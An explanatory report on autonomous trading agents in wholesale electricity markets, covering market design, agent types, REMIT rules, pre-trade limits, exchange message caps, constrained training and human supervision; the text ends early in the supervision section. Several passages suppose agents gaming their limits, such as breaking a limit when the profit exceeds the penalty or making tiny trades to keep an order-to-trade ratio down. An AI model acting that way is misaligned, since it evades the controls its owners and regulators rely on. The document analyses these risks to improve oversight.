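# Autonomous trading agents in wholesale electricity markets: limits, human override and the risk of manipulation

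## How is electricity traded, and what do trading agents do?

In wholesale electricity markets, the owners of power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries sell electricity to the companies that supply homes and businesses, to large industrial users, and to traders who own no plant. Software now places, changes and cancels many of the orders in these markets. A trading agent is a program that decides whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to trade, with little or no human involvement in each order. Much of the work is routine, such as selling a battery's stored energy when evening prices are highest, or buying back power that a wind farm has sold but will not produce. These trades make sense only in light of the market's timetable, which follows from a physical constraint.

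A power grid stores almost no energy, so production has to equal consumption, plus the losses in the wires, at every moment. If consumption exceeds production, the shortfall is drawn from the momentum of the spinning generators. This slows them down and lowers the frequency of the alternating current below its standard value, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia. A surplus raises the frequency. Small deviations do little harm, but large ones make protective equipment disconnect power stations and then customers. Gas networks have some leeway to be out of balance, as the Dutch energy and competition regulator points out in ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), but electricity networks have far less.

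No market can match buyers and sellers second by second. Traders therefore buy and sell electricity for blocks of time. A system operator, which keeps supply and demand on the grid equal in real time, covers any imbalance the trades leave.

### One delivery hour, from auction to settlement

In the European Union, electricity for a given hour, such as 18:00 to 19:00 on a Wednesday, is first traded in the day-ahead auction. By about noon on Tuesday, sellers tell a power exchange how much they would produce at each price, and buyers tell it how much they would take. The auction software sorts the offers from lowest to highest price and the bids from highest to lowest, then sets the price where the two curves cross. Every successful seller receives that price, even if it offered to sell for less. Europe's exchanges run the calculation jointly so that cheap power can flow across borders as long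 as the lines have room. About 1,900 TWh went through this coupled auction in 2025, according to the *CACM Annual Report 2025* of the NEMO Committee, the exchanges' association.

Until the autumn of 2025, the auction set one price for the whole hour. Each quarter-hour is now a separate product with its own price, because wind and solar output can plunge within minutes, according to Energy Connects' *European Power Gets Biggest Shakeup in Years With 15-Minute Trades*.

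By Tuesday afternoon, participants know what they have sold or bought in the day-ahead auction, but then clouds may arrive early, a turbine may fail or the evening may turn out colder than expected. The intraday market lets them adjust their positions between that auction and shortly before delivery. It holds a few auctions at set times, with continuous trading in between, in which buyers and sellers post orders in an electronic order book and the exchange matches any two that fit. The NEMO Committee puts the volumes for 2025 at about 100 TWh in the intraday auctions and 287 TWh in continuous trading. Intraday volumes are small compared with day-ahead volumes but are growing faster. On EPEX SPOT, the Paris-based exchange that figures in most of the statistics on automation, intraday volume rose 13% in 2025 to 241 TWh, while day-ahead volume rose 3% to 676 TWh, according to its parent, EEX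 Group (2026).

Trading for the quarter-hour starting at 18:00 closes between an hour and a few minutes before 18:00, depending on the country and on whether the trade crosses a border. After that, a participant can't correct an error by trading. The system operator then balances supply and demand by calling on plants, batteries and large consumers that have offered to raise or lower their output or consumption at short notice, and pays them for doing so.

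After each quarter-hour, meter readings show how much each participant delivered or consumed. The difference between that amount and what the participant had traded is its imbalance, for which it pays or receives the imbalance price. This price reflects what balancing cost the system operator. It tends to be high when the whole system was short of power, so a participant that was also short pays a lot, while one that had a surplus earns a lot. Nobody knows the price for certain while trading is still open.

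Australia's National Electricity Market skips most of this sequence. It has no day-ahead auction that commits anyone to a quantity. Each generator submits ten prices to the market operator, with a quantity for each. Every five minutes, the operator ranks all the bids from cheapest to most expensive, tells each plant how much to produce, and sets one clearing price per region. The ten prices are fixed the night before, but a generator can move megawatts from one price band to another until virtually the start of the dispatch calculation, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC). A generator with a 100 MW plant might start the evening offering 60 MW at $40 and 40 MW at $300, then move the 40 MW down to the $40 band when a rival's unit fails and it wants to be sure of running. It could also move megawatts to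 a higher band.

A European agent mostly manages the gap between the quantity it has committed to and its forecast, by trading specified quantities against other participants' orders. An Australian agent, which has made no such commitment to the operator, can rearrange the ten quantities in its offer up to 288 times a day before a central computer sets dispatch for all participants at once.

### Correcting a position during the day

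Suppose a wind farm has sold 100 MWh for that Wednesday hour. At 15:00 a new weather forecast cuts its expected output to 80 MWh, leaving it 20 MWh short. The farm can buy the missing energy in the intraday market, which is called an intraday correction, or do nothing and settle the difference at the imbalance price. At an intraday price of €70 per MWh, the correction costs 20 × 70 = €1,400. If the farm does nothing and the imbalance price is €150 per MWh, it pays 20 × 150 = €3,000, which is €1,600 more.

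The saving depends on the imbalance price, which the farm learns only when it is too late to trade. If that price had been €40, doing nothing would have cost €800, and the correction would have cost €600 more. An agent designed only to minimise average cost would buy whenever the intraday price was below its estimate of the imbalance price. Most owners would pay something extra to avoid evenings with large losses.

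Several complications make this task suited to software. First, the €70 may be an average across several sellers' offers. The order book might hold 5 MWh at €66 per MWh, another 5 at €68 and 10 at €73. Buying all 20 MWh costs 330 + 340 + 730 = €1,400, an average of €70 per MWh. The last megawatt-hours are the most expensive because the purchase has already used up the cheaper offers. An agent can buy a little, wait for new offers and buy again. According to ACM's interviewees, intraday trades of 100 MWh used to be typical, and some are now as small as 0.01 MWh.

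The farm also has to balance each quarter-hour, and it had sold 25 MWh in each. If the wind is fading, the new forecast may be 24, 21, 18 and 17 MWh, which adds up to 80 but leaves shortfalls of 1, 4, 7 and 8. A flat hourly block of 20 MWh would add 5 MWh to each quarter, leaving the farm 4 and 1 MWh over in the first two and 2 and 3 MWh short in the last two. The farm would be out of balance in every settlement period, even though its total for the hour was right. It therefore needs four separate purchases, and it needs to revisit them with each new forecast, selling some energy back if the wind recovers. In the Netherlands, ACM counts 168 intraday products per delivery day: 24 for hours, 48 for half-hours and 96 for quarter-hours. Its interviewees said that keeping a wind portfolio balanced across all of them by hand would take too many people.

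Some agents trade for firms that own no wind farms or other physical assets. ACM describes market making, in which a trader keeps a buy order and a slightly higher-priced sell order in the book and earns the difference. It also describes spread trading, which exploits price gaps between places, times or fuels. One trading platform told ACM that firms without physical assets accounted for around half of intraday power volume. The wind farm may therefore buy its 20 MWh from another producer, or from an agent that expects to buy the same amount of energy at a lower price a few minutes later.

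### How agents decide

ACM distinguishes programs by which steps of a trade they handle. A signal generator recommends a trade, an execution algorithm carries out somebody else's decision, and a trading algorithm does both. In ACM's survey, roughly nine of the twelve respondents that used or developed algorithms for power worked with each of these types. The sample is small, and about a fifth of the recipients answered the survey. How a program reaches its decision matters more for supervision, and programs do this in four broad ways.

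The simplest agents follow fixed rules. An agent's whole strategy might be "Buy up to 20 MWh for the 18:00 hour if anyone offers it at €75 or less." A person who reads the rule and knows the order book can predict what the agent will do. ACM describes an intermediate step in which a person still writes the rule but the program updates the price limit as new information arrives. Traders routinely use rule-based agents in live markets.

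Other agents optimise over forecasts. The designer specifies the plant's constraints and the owner's objective, and a solver searches for the best schedule. For a battery, the solver takes a forecast price for each quarter-hour and looks for the charging and discharging schedule that earns the most, given the battery's capacity, its maximum power and the energy it loses on each cycle. The agent commits to the first step, waits for a new forecast and solves the problem again. *MARS-DA* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a rolling optimiser of this kind to represent the industry's standard practice without learning. An optimiser's behaviour is harder to predict than a rule-based agent's, but people can read its objective and constraints, and they can usually trace a strange bid to a strange forecast.

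In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each outcome, instead of a written strategy. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring high scores. The result is a policy, usually stored in a neural network, that maps the situation the agent observes to the action it takes. To find better actions than the best it knows, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions whose value it does not yet know. In a live market, exploration costs real money and sends real orders to other traders, which is a strong reason to train the agent in a simulator first.

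Chen and colleagues' system shows the parts at work. It bids for an imaginary 100 MW gas-fired plant, using recorded prices from PJM, which runs the grid and the market in a large part of the eastern United States. American markets of this type settle twice, once at the day-ahead price and once at a real-time price. In every hour the agent observes prices, their recent volatility, the demand forecast and the state of the plant, and it chooses one number, α, between 0 and 1. That is the share of capacity it sells day-ahead; the rest goes to the real-time market. The hour's profit is

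profit = (day-ahead price × 100α) + (real-time price × 100(1 − α)) − fuel − start-up costs − penalties.

With a day-ahead price of $40, a real-time price of $55, fuel at $30 per MWh and α = 0.7, the plant earns 2,800 + 1,650 − 3,000 = $1,450, before any start-up cost or penalty. Selling everything in real time would have earned $2,500, but would have lost money if the real-time price had collapsed. Chen and colleagues trained one agent to seek profit in the day-ahead market, another to seek it in the real-time market, and a third to blend the two. They used data from 2018 to 2021 for training, and tested on 2022 and on the year from September 2024. The blend gave better returns for the risk taken than the alternatives, including the rolling optimiser.

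Two features of this experiment bear on everything that anyone might conclude from work like it. The prices are historical, so the agent's bids cannot move them. A simulation of that design can show whether a policy copes with volatile prices, and it cannot show whether the policy would learn to push prices around. The other feature is the reward itself. To discourage gambling, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of profit, so that the third agent maximises

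reward = profit/1,000 − 2.5 × (profit/100)².

If profit is in dollars per hour, this expression peaks at a profit of $2 and turns negative above $4, an absurd target for a 100 MW plant. Presumably the constants assume a larger unit. But an agent trained on the formula would try to maximize it either way, and its training would include no sign that the owner had meant something else.

It is difficult to establish from public sources whether anyone runs a reinforcement learner in a power market with real money. Some respondents to ACM's survey used or were developing machine learning, but the survey does not separate the two. They applied it mainly to generating signals and, for power, also to trading algorithms. ACM also describes self-learning programs that learn from past data how much profit a choice yields in a given state of the order book, which is close to reinforcement learning. The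 survey is decent evidence that learning agents are in live power trading or near it, but it does not show that any of them learns by trial and error.

The fourth kind builds on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that can also operate other software. Such an agent could read outage notices, weather bulletins and a risk manager's written instructions, consult a price forecast, and then place an order or change the settings of a faster program. Changing the settings of a faster program seems better suited to continuous trading, where ACM reports that rival algorithms improve on a manual trader's price within milliseconds. The overview of algorithmic trading in *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency that monitors wholesale energy trading, does not discuss language models. This is only weak evidence that firms aren't using them, since firms have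 good reason to keep their strategies private and models that can use tools in this way are on general sale. For now, this kind of agent is a plausible design with no documented live case.

### The legal definition and the scale of use

European law does not make these distinctions. REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets, has included a definition of algorithmic trading since its 2024 revision. The definition covers trading in wholesale energy products in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, when, at what price or in what quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition includes high-frequency trading but excludes systems used only to route orders to one or more marketplaces,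 to process orders without determining any trading parameter, or to confirm orders and handle completed trades. EU financial law has used almost identical wording since 2014.

ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) explains what counts as algorithmic trading. It includes programs a firm has built for itself, products from outside vendors, whatever their complexity, and an exchange's own execution service if it slices orders or redirects the unfilled part of them elsewhere. Standard order types do not count. An iceberg order, for example, shows only a fixed portion of its volume at a time, and that portion does not react to anything. Signal generators do not count either, because a human must still review the advice and act on it.

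The definition therefore depends on whether software acts or only advises. It covers the one-sentence rule about €75 but not a neural network that recommends every trade to a person who clicks "accept". This is sensible if the worry is orders that no person has looked at, but it also means that a count of algorithmic trading does not measure how much of it comes from learning agents.

Estimates of how much trading is automated are less exact than they look. ACER, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that automated systems executed 44% of the volume on EPEX in 2020 and 70% in 2024. S&P Global (2023) cites exchange data showing that 59% of continuous-market volume on EPEX and 83% of orders arrived through software interfaces in 2022. Helmut Spindler, chief executive of the trading-software firm PowerBot, warned in the same article that an order can arrive this way without a program having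 created it. The 59% for 2022 is close to the midpoint of ACER's figures for 2020 and 2024, so all three may rest on the same kind of count. If so, 70% is better read as an upper limit on the automated share in 2024.

Estimates for Europe as a whole are lower. Spindler thought that algorithms might execute around half of continuous intraday volume. In *Power markets come of age*, an article by the futures trade body FIA, market participants give a similar figure for Europe and up to 73% for Germany on EPEX. These are informed guesses by people in the business, some of whom sell the software. Firms' own declarations are no better guide, since only 671 of the 21,169 participants on the EU's register have said they trade algorithmically. Still, every source suggests that the share is large and rising.

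A second measure, the order-to-trade ratio, does not depend on anyone's label. It divides the number of order submissions, changes and cancellations by the number of completed trades. An agent that posts an order, changes its price three times and then trades has a ratio of four. ACER found that the ratio for continuous intraday electricity trading rose markedly and roughly linearly from 2016 to 2025. The rise was steeper in gas, where growth looked exponential for the main Dutch month-ahead contract. A rising ratio is consistent with the spread of programs that reprice their orders whenever the order book changes, but the data alone do not prove that these programs are the cause. EPEX SPOT's *Annual Power Trading Results 2024* (2025) mentions an upgrade of the exchange's intraday system to handle more than 11 million orders a day on average. Some exchanges cap how many orders a participant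 may send within a short time.

### The benefits claimed

Users of trading agents generally view them favourably. Of 19 respondents to ACM's survey, 17 expected algorithms to increase liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price), and 13 expected prices to reflect new information more efficiently. Market-making agents compete to post the best price, which narrows the spread between the highest buy order and the lowest sell order. A wind farm that needs 20 MWh at 15:00 then finds a seller sooner and pays less. ACER lists similar advantages, as well as lower trading costs and fewer human errors. A program does not make typing errors, although it can repeat a programmer's mistake many times before anyone notices.

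There is more agreement about these claims than evidence for them. ACM analysed no trading data. Much of the literature it reviewed concerns financial markets, and ACER takes its list of benefits partly from the preamble to an EU law on financial instruments. Some of ACM's interviewees also said that the best prices in the order book apply to tiny volumes, so a manual trader who needs a larger quantity ends up paying well above the price on the screen. A narrow spread on 0.1 MWh is of little use to a buyer who needs 20 MWh. One survey respondent added that algorithms withdraw their remaining orders once someone has accepted some of them. Seven of the 19 respondents expected more volatility.

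For small producers, the most important claim about trading agents is that they make it easier to enter the market. AEMC argues that automatic bidding software lowers the barriers for generators because they no longer depend on people to make complicated bidding decisions. This should apply especially to small batteries, though AEMC does not single them out. The operator of a battery in Australia has to choose whether to charge, discharge or wait in each five-minute interval, day and night. A small battery would not earn enough to pay for a trading desk, but it might well earn enough to pay for a subscription to a vendor's agent. ACM found opinion divided on whether entry gets easier overall. Ready-made products are spreading, but according to the literature it reviewed, newcomers need data and expertise to compete with established algorithms. Of the 15 firms that told ACM where their algorithms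 came from, 8 built all of them in-house, 6 combined their own with purchased ones, and one relied entirely on a third party.

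## What limits are placed on an agent's trading?

A firm that subscribes to a vendor's agent is responsible for every order the agent sends, just as if its own staff had written the program. Article 5a, which the 2024 revision added to REMIT, requires any firm that trades algorithmically to keep its systems within appropriate limits and to prevent erroneous orders. The article sets no numerical limits, so each firm chooses its own, and much of the practical advice on choosing them comes from the industry. For example, Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, wrote *REMIT Best Practice* (2026) with twenty companies and associations, most of them energy traders. The guide gives a fair picture of what careful firms consider normal, although the firms that have to follow its advice also helped write it.

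Most limits are pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. The firm runs some in its own software, and the exchange runs others. A firm that is not a member of the exchange may trade through a member's connection, which is called direct electronic access. REMIT requires the member providing this access to have risk controls as well.

### One order and its checks

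Suppose again that the wind farm is 20 MWh short for the hour from 18:00, and its agent prepares an order to buy that amount at up to €75 per MWh. A price check, or collar, compares the €75 with a reference such as the last traded price. If the last trade was at €70 and the collar allows prices within €30 of the reference, the order passes. The software would reject an order at €750, which a misplaced decimal point or a corrupted price forecast could produce.

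The firm has to set this collar itself, because the exchanges' own price limits are too wide to catch such a mistake. In 2017, ACER set limits of −€9,999 and €9,999 per MWh for continuous intraday trading, according to CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024), a decision against a trading firm, mentions orders to buy at prices between −€4,948 and −€9,898.50. No seller would have agreed to pay the firm thousands of euros for every megawatt-hour it took, but OMIE, the exchange for Spain and Portugal, accepted the orders as valid.

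A collar can also block a good order. If a large power station fails and the market jumps from €70 to €200, a collar still centred on €70 stops the farm from buying just when a shortfall is likely to be expensive. A collar that follows the market avoids this if the reference price is sound.

A size check stops orders that are far too large. Nord Pool gives the example of a trader who types 200 MW for a plant that can produce only 20 MW. A limit equal to the plant's capacity would catch the error. The software can ask a human trader to confirm a suspicious order. An agent that has miscalculated would presumably confirm its own mistake, so the check has to reject the order or refer it to a person.

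The harm from entering the wrong quantity in an order depends on the order's price. In another of Nord Pool's examples, a firm offers 500 MW more than it meant to in a day-ahead auction. It sells the extra 500 MW by mistake if it asks for €30 per MWh and the auction clears at €40, but sells none of it if it asks for €250 and the auction clears at €50.

Finland had a severe case of the first kind in November 2023, though it was caused by human error, not a trading agent. The trading company Kinect Energy mistakenly offered about 5,800 MW for sale in the day-ahead auction, in a country that consumes about 9,000 MW on average. The auction accepted the offer, and for part of the following day the Finnish price fell to −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allowed. The result stood, so producers who had sold power for those hours had to pay to deliver it.

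A volume limit tied to the firm's own customers and plants would have stopped that order. A rule against selling below, say, −€50 would have left the quantity wrong but kept the firm from selling it any lower. The price could reach the floor only because someone was offering the surplus at any price. Nord Pool also runs its own check, which compares day-ahead offers with those of previous days and flags large differences. Its staff may then telephone the firm, but if nobody answers, the auction may run with the abnormal order in it. In continuous trading, there is no time for a phone call because matching orders trade at once.

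The wind farm's order has now passed the price and size checks, but several orders that each pass can still add up to too large a position. If the exchange's confirmation of a purchase goes missing, the agent may calculate that it is still short and buy the same 20 MWh again. A position limit caps the total that the agent may buy or sell for one delivery period. Once the agent reaches the limit, the check lets through only orders that reduce the position. The check must count open orders as well as completed trades. If the limit is 30 MWh and an agent has bought 20 MWh, a check that counts only trades would allow two more open orders to buy 10 MWh each. The agent would then own 40 MWh if both orders were filled.

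The firm sets its position limits in megawatt-hours, while clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay one if the other defaults, set limits in money. ECC's *Risk Management Services* (2026) provides for cash limits on continuous trading at EPEX SPOT. Nord Pool's contributors see no need for firms to control credit risk separately, because power positions are small compared with those in financial markets and firms settle them quickly.

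A loss limit stops a strategy that passes every other check but still loses money. An agent with a biased forecast might buy 10 MWh at €72 and sell it at €70, a trivial loss of €20 that grows to €10,000 if the trade is repeated 500 times. The firm sets the limit, and an access provider has good reason to set one too if it would have to cover its customer's debts. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops placing orders and alerts a person, who may use the kill function to cancel the orders still in the book.

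An electricity trader that stops trading must still settle its open positions, whereas a firm that stops trading shares just keeps the shares it has. For example, a wind farm whose agent stops while it is 20 MWh short for 18:00 will still be short at that time, and will pay an imbalance price that it doesn't know in advance. A limit that halts an agent therefore needs a backup, such as a trader on duty or a simpler program that only closes open positions.

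The capacity check keeps an agent from selling energy that its plant cannot deliver. For a wind farm or a gas plant, this mostly means comparing sales with available output. For a battery, the check also has to track how much energy is stored over time. A full battery that holds 10 MWh can deliver 10 MWh in the hour from 18:00 or in the hour from 19:00, but not in both, because it has no time to recharge between them. The firm has to make this check because the exchange generally doesn't know how full the battery is.

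The data for the capacity check can create a legal problem. If a turbine has failed and the firm has not yet announced it, the failure may be inside information, and REMIT forbids trading on it. Nord Pool therefore warns firms to keep unannounced outages out of the availability data that their trading tools use. This means the check may use a capacity figure that the firm knows is wrong, so halting the agent until the firm announces the outage is safer.

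The remaining limits apply to the stream of orders. A cap on trades per delivery period keeps an agent from paying to reverse its own decisions, and a cap on messages keeps it from flooding the exchange. Nord Pool recommends building an order-to-trade limit into the agent, partly because two agents with similar or opposite strategies can endlessly reprice their orders in response to each other.

### Message limits on the exchanges

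In April 2022 OMIE published Instruction 1/2022, one of the more detailed sets of exchange rules. Participants' programs had been sending so many messages that OMIE feared delays for everyone, including firms that sent few. From 10 October 2022, according to CNMC, each participant had to leave at least eight seconds between messages containing offers. If a message came too soon, OMIE voided all of it, which typically meant 24 offers to sell, one for each hour of the next day. OMIE also voided any message containing an offer for the next day if it was sent before trading in those contracts opened at 15:10.

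The instruction created two order-to-trade ratios:

contract ratio = orders one unit sends for one contract ÷ its orders for that contract that match

daily ratio = orders one participant sends for one delivery day ÷ its orders for that day that match

Both ratios count an order that matches in several pieces as one. A firm that sends many unmatched orders for a single contract can have a high ratio for that contract but a moderate ratio for the day. Suppose a firm with a single unit sends 300 orders for the 18:00 contract, and 3 of them match. For each of the other 23 hours it sends 10 orders, of which 5 match. Its contract ratio for 18:00 is 100, but its daily ratio is only 530 ÷ 118, or about 4.5.

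The penalty for abusive use was loss of automated access. The trading firm Axpo told CNMC that the instruction allowed up to four breaches a month of some of its limits, but had no such allowance for the minimum time between messages. OMIE disabled Axpo's program in December 2022.

The eight-second rule did not stop firms from flooding OMIE with messages. At the time, OMIE's market rules put the first valid offer received after 15:10 first in line for high-priced export sales to France later in the evening. OMIE discarded messages that came too soon, but only after they had taken up a place in its processing queue. In December 2022 it received more than 20,000 messages within five minutes, of which one was valid. ACER's *REMIT breaches* reports that CNMC later fined Axpo and another firm, Gesternova, over the flooding. Firms kept competing to be first after 15:10 until the market rules changed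 in March 2023. A rate limit protects a queue only if it blocks surplus messages before they enter, and even then it does not remove the incentive to send them.

CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024) records another objection, from Gesternova, that the minimum wait applied separately to each registered participant, so anyone who controlled several could send messages from each in turn. The firm had an interest in criticising the rule, but its point is good and applies to any limit that an exchange counts per account.

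The length of the minimum wait is also unclear from the files. CNMC gives it as eight seconds in both decisions. Gesternova referred to a wait of 80 milliseconds, which it said OMIE had announced in November 2022 for changes to existing offers only, and Axpo's defence also relied on 80 milliseconds. These may be two separate rules. A participant could send up to 450 messages an hour with an eight-second wait, or 45,000 with an 80-millisecond wait.

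Other exchanges charge for excess messages. EEX, the German energy exchange whose group includes EPEX SPOT, applies an order-to-trade ratio to all its participants. EEX's *Order Transaction Ratio* (2025) exempts auctions and firms whose orders fulfil an obligation to provide liquidity. The second exemption makes sense because market makers have to reprice their orders whenever the market moves, even if nobody trades with them. Until October 2026, EEX charged one fee for too many entries per trade and another for too many entries in high-frequency trading. Since then, according to its *Price List* (2026), it has charged for breaches of the ratio and for an excessive number of entries.

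A profit-seeking agent can treat a fee as another trading cost and pay it whenever the extra messages are worth more. A block prevents those messages, but it may also stop an honest firm that urgently needs to correct its position. An agent close to a ratio limit could avoid breaching it by making a few very small trades just to bring the ratio down.

### What a cap on corrections costs

A firm may also want to trade less for its own benefit. Suppose the wind farm has sold 100 MWh for one hour. Its forecast then moves from 100 to 80, 95, 82 and finally 90 MWh, and the farm delivers 90. Each megawatt-hour it buys or sells costs it a total of €2 in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The market price stays the same throughout.

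An agent with no limit follows every forecast and trades 20, 15, 13 and 8 MWh. A second agent may trade only twice. A third trades only when its position differs from the forecast by at least 16 MWh.

| Forecast (MWh) | Sold position, no limit | Sold position, two trades at most | Sold position, 16 MWh minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 80 |
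| 82 | 82 | 95 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| **Total traded** | 56 MWh | 35 MWh | 20 MWh |
| **Trading cost** | €112 | €70 | €40 |
| **Imbalance at delivery** | none | 5 MWh short | 10 MWh over |

The two-trade cap saves €42 in trading costs but leaves the farm 5 MWh short. Without the cap, the farm would have bought those 5 MWh at the market price, so the cap saves money overall only if the imbalance price is less than €8.40 per MWh (€42 ÷ 5 MWh) above the market price. On a tight evening the difference can be many times that, and in the first section's example it was €80.

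With a minimum change of 16 MWh, the farm saves €72 and ends with a surplus of 10 MWh. It receives the imbalance price for that surplus instead of the market price, so the rule makes money overall if the imbalance price is less than €7.20 per MWh below the market price. The result is sensitive to the minimum chosen. A minimum of 10 MWh would have skipped only the last trade, saving €16 and leaving a surplus of 8 MWh.

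The more important difference appears when the forecast changes late. Suppose the last forecast had been 60 MWh. The agent with the two-trade cap has used its trades on the early forecasts, which are usually the least accurate, and is left 35 MWh short. The agent with the minimum change has a gap of 20 MWh, buys 20 and is balanced. As long as it can find a counterparty, its gap stays below 16 MWh once it has responded to each forecast, whereas the cap doesn't limit the imbalance.

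The minimum change does not limit the number of trades. Without a cap, if a faulty data feed alternates between 100 and 80 MWh every minute, the agent buys or sells 20 MWh every minute until someone notices. A sensible firm would probably use both limits, with a fairly high cap and one trade reserved for the final forecast.

The cap should also count decisions rather than completed trades, because one decision can produce several trades. In the first section, the farm bought its 20 MWh by accepting three sell orders, of 5, 5 and 10 MWh. If each order counted as a trade, a cap of two would stop the purchase at 10 MWh.

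### Building limits into a learning agent

All the checks described so far are external to the agent and work the same way whether a person or a neural network produced the order. The designer of a learning agent can also build limits into its training.

The simplest way to enforce limits is to penalise violations in the agent's reward. Chen and colleagues do this for their simulated gas plant. If the plant changes its output too quickly, or switches on or off too soon after the last switch, the simulator subtracts a fine from its profit. The agent then treats a violation as an expense, so if breaking a limit earns $3,000 and the fine is $1,000, it maximises its reward by breaking the limit. A fine of $10,000 would remove the incentive in this case, but very large fines can teach an agent to avoid even legal, profitable trades near the limit. Even a well-chosen fine doesn't guarantee that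 the agent will obey the limit in situations it rarely met in training.

The same experiment also contains a limit that the agent cannot break. The neural network produces a number *a* between −1 and 1, and the software converts it into the share of capacity to sell day-ahead:

α = (a + 1)/2, day-ahead sale = α × 100 MW

The formula keeps the sale between 0 and 100 MW from the first hour of training, whatever the network has learned. The limit is correct only while the plant's capacity is 100 MW. If a fault cuts capacity to 80 MW and nobody updates the formula, an α of 0.9 sells 90 MW, 10 MW more than the plant can produce.

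Chen and colleagues compare their agents on four measures, which cover returns, losses and how well the agents adapt to market conditions. None of these measures includes how often an agent broke one of the plant's limits, so the study cannot show how well the fines worked.

In constrained training, the designer states the limit separately from the reward:

maximise average profit, subject to average violation ≤ d

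A common way to solve this is to maximise profit − λ × violation and to adjust λ during training. When the average violation is above *d*, the training program raises λ, and when it is below, the program lowers λ, though never below zero:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average violation − d))

Here η is a small number that sets the speed of adjustment. This is still a penalty, but the designer no longer has to guess its size. If training converges, and if the real market resembles the training data, the agent meets the limit on average.

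Many of the limits in this section are weak if they are enforced only on average. An agent allowed to exceed its position limit by an average of 1 MWh per hour could exceed it by 100 MWh in one hour out of a hundred and still comply. A price collar enforced this way would be useless, because a hundred ordinary orders could offset an absurd one. Constrained training is better suited to limits that are themselves averages, such as a monthly order-to-trade ratio or battery wear.

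One of the agents that Chen and colleagues use for comparison was trained to improve its average result in the worst 5% of cases. This training should make large losses rarer or smaller, but it sets no maximum loss for any single hour.

The remaining option is a separate check between the learned policy and the exchange. It determines which orders the rules permit at that moment, then passes each order the agent proposes, blocks it, or replaces it with the closest permitted one. If the agent proposes to sell 130 MWh and the plant has only 100 MWh available, the check reduces the order to 100 MWh.

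Whether to correct or block an order that exceeds a limit depends on why the order is wrong. A small overshoot is routine, and correcting it keeps the plant in the market. An order to sell 200 MW from a 20 MW plant suggests that an input is corrupt. Blocking is better in that case, because the closest permitted order would still sell the plant's entire capacity based on an unreliable number.

A separate check can guarantee that every order complies, whatever the agent has learned, but only if every order passes through it and the data on prices, positions and capacity are accurate and recent. The check must also cover enough future hours together, because a check that tests each hour alone can approve two sales that a battery cannot both deliver. It must cover all of a firm's agents together as well, since two agents that may each sell 20 MW from the same 20 MW plant can sell 40 MW between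 them.

It also has to be possible to write the rule as a test of an order or a position. That is easy for a maximum price but much harder for the ban on giving the market misleading signals, because an order that is harmless alone may mislead in combination with others.

The check also affects what the agent learns. If the designer adds it only after training, the agent meets blocks and corrections it has never experienced, and may respond badly. If the check is present from the start but correction carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to stay within the limits and may rely on the check constantly. A small penalty for each correction deals with this. A sensible design uses a separate check to enforce limits that must never be broken, and training to make the agent profitable within them.

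### Testing before release

Limits work only if the software applies them correctly, so firms test the agent and its controls together before using them in a live market. Nord Pool recommends two kinds of test, both outside the real trading system. One checks whether the agent can communicate correctly with the exchange, and the other checks whether it trades as its designers intended. An agent can pass the first and fail the second, so an exchange's technical approval of a vendor's product does not make the product compliant with REMIT.

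In the suggested scenarios for the second kind of test, the firm can run the agent against another algorithm with a similar or opposing strategy, or interrupt continuous trading for maintenance or an intraday auction. It can also try to trick the agent into causing a drastic price movement, or feed in an erroneous order to see whether the agent multiplies it. Replaying historical prices cannot cover most of these scenarios, so the firm needs a simulator in which other traders respond, and the test is only as realistic as those simulated traders.

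Nord Pool advises that someone other than the developer should approve the agent before release, based on a plain-language description, a risk assessment and the test results. The approval can specify a range for each limit, within which traders can adjust the agent without repeating the whole process. Material changes require a new approval. This process suits software that changes a few times a year, but an agent that retrains itself every night would need either a new approval every day or a clear rule about how far its behaviour may drift before someone must review it again.

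A firm can also release an agent gradually. Under what Nord Pool calls the 100-10 rule, the agent may take positions of only 10% of its intended mandate during its first 100 hours. This limits the cost of unexpected problems, but the trial is not very demanding. A hundred hours is just over four days, which may well pass without a price spike or a large plant failure. An agent that buys 2 MWh at a time also hardly moves the price, so the firm will learn little about what happens when the agent buys 20 MWh.

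Not all firms follow this advice. The Dutch regulator, ACM, examined documents from companies trading electricity and gas and published the results in December 2025 as *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*. All the firms it approached said they used pre-trade controls, and most said they checked them regularly. Their procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms were much less complete. Most firms had made someone independent responsible for approving or overseeing the algorithms, but at others it was less clear who did what. ACM wants duties divided so that, for example, a trader cannot simply raise a limit.

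This is better evidence than ACM's 2024 study, which relied on what firms said and did not examine whether they followed their own procedures. But it does not show how tight the limits are. ACM warned in 2024 that a limit set too high or too wide may restrict nothing in practice. For example, a 200 MW size limit on a 20 MW plant would still count as a pre-trade control. The firms also differed in how they monitored their agents after release. Some used automated checks to detect irregular trading, while others checked by hand, and only occasionally.

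## Can people supervise an agent and stop it in time?

Pre-trade controls stop only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. A firm relies on people to catch the rest. They can approve each order before it goes out, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or review its trading afterwards. How well these checks work depends mostly on how much time the market allows.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

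Having people approve every order gives them the most control, but it is nearly impossible in continuous intraday trading. Suppose an agent keeps one order open for each of the next 24 quarter-hours and changes each price once a minute. If a trader needs ten seconds to read and approve a change, every minute of trading creates four minutes of work. Four traders could barely keep up, and each change would still arrive ten seconds late in a market where rival programs respond within milliseconds.

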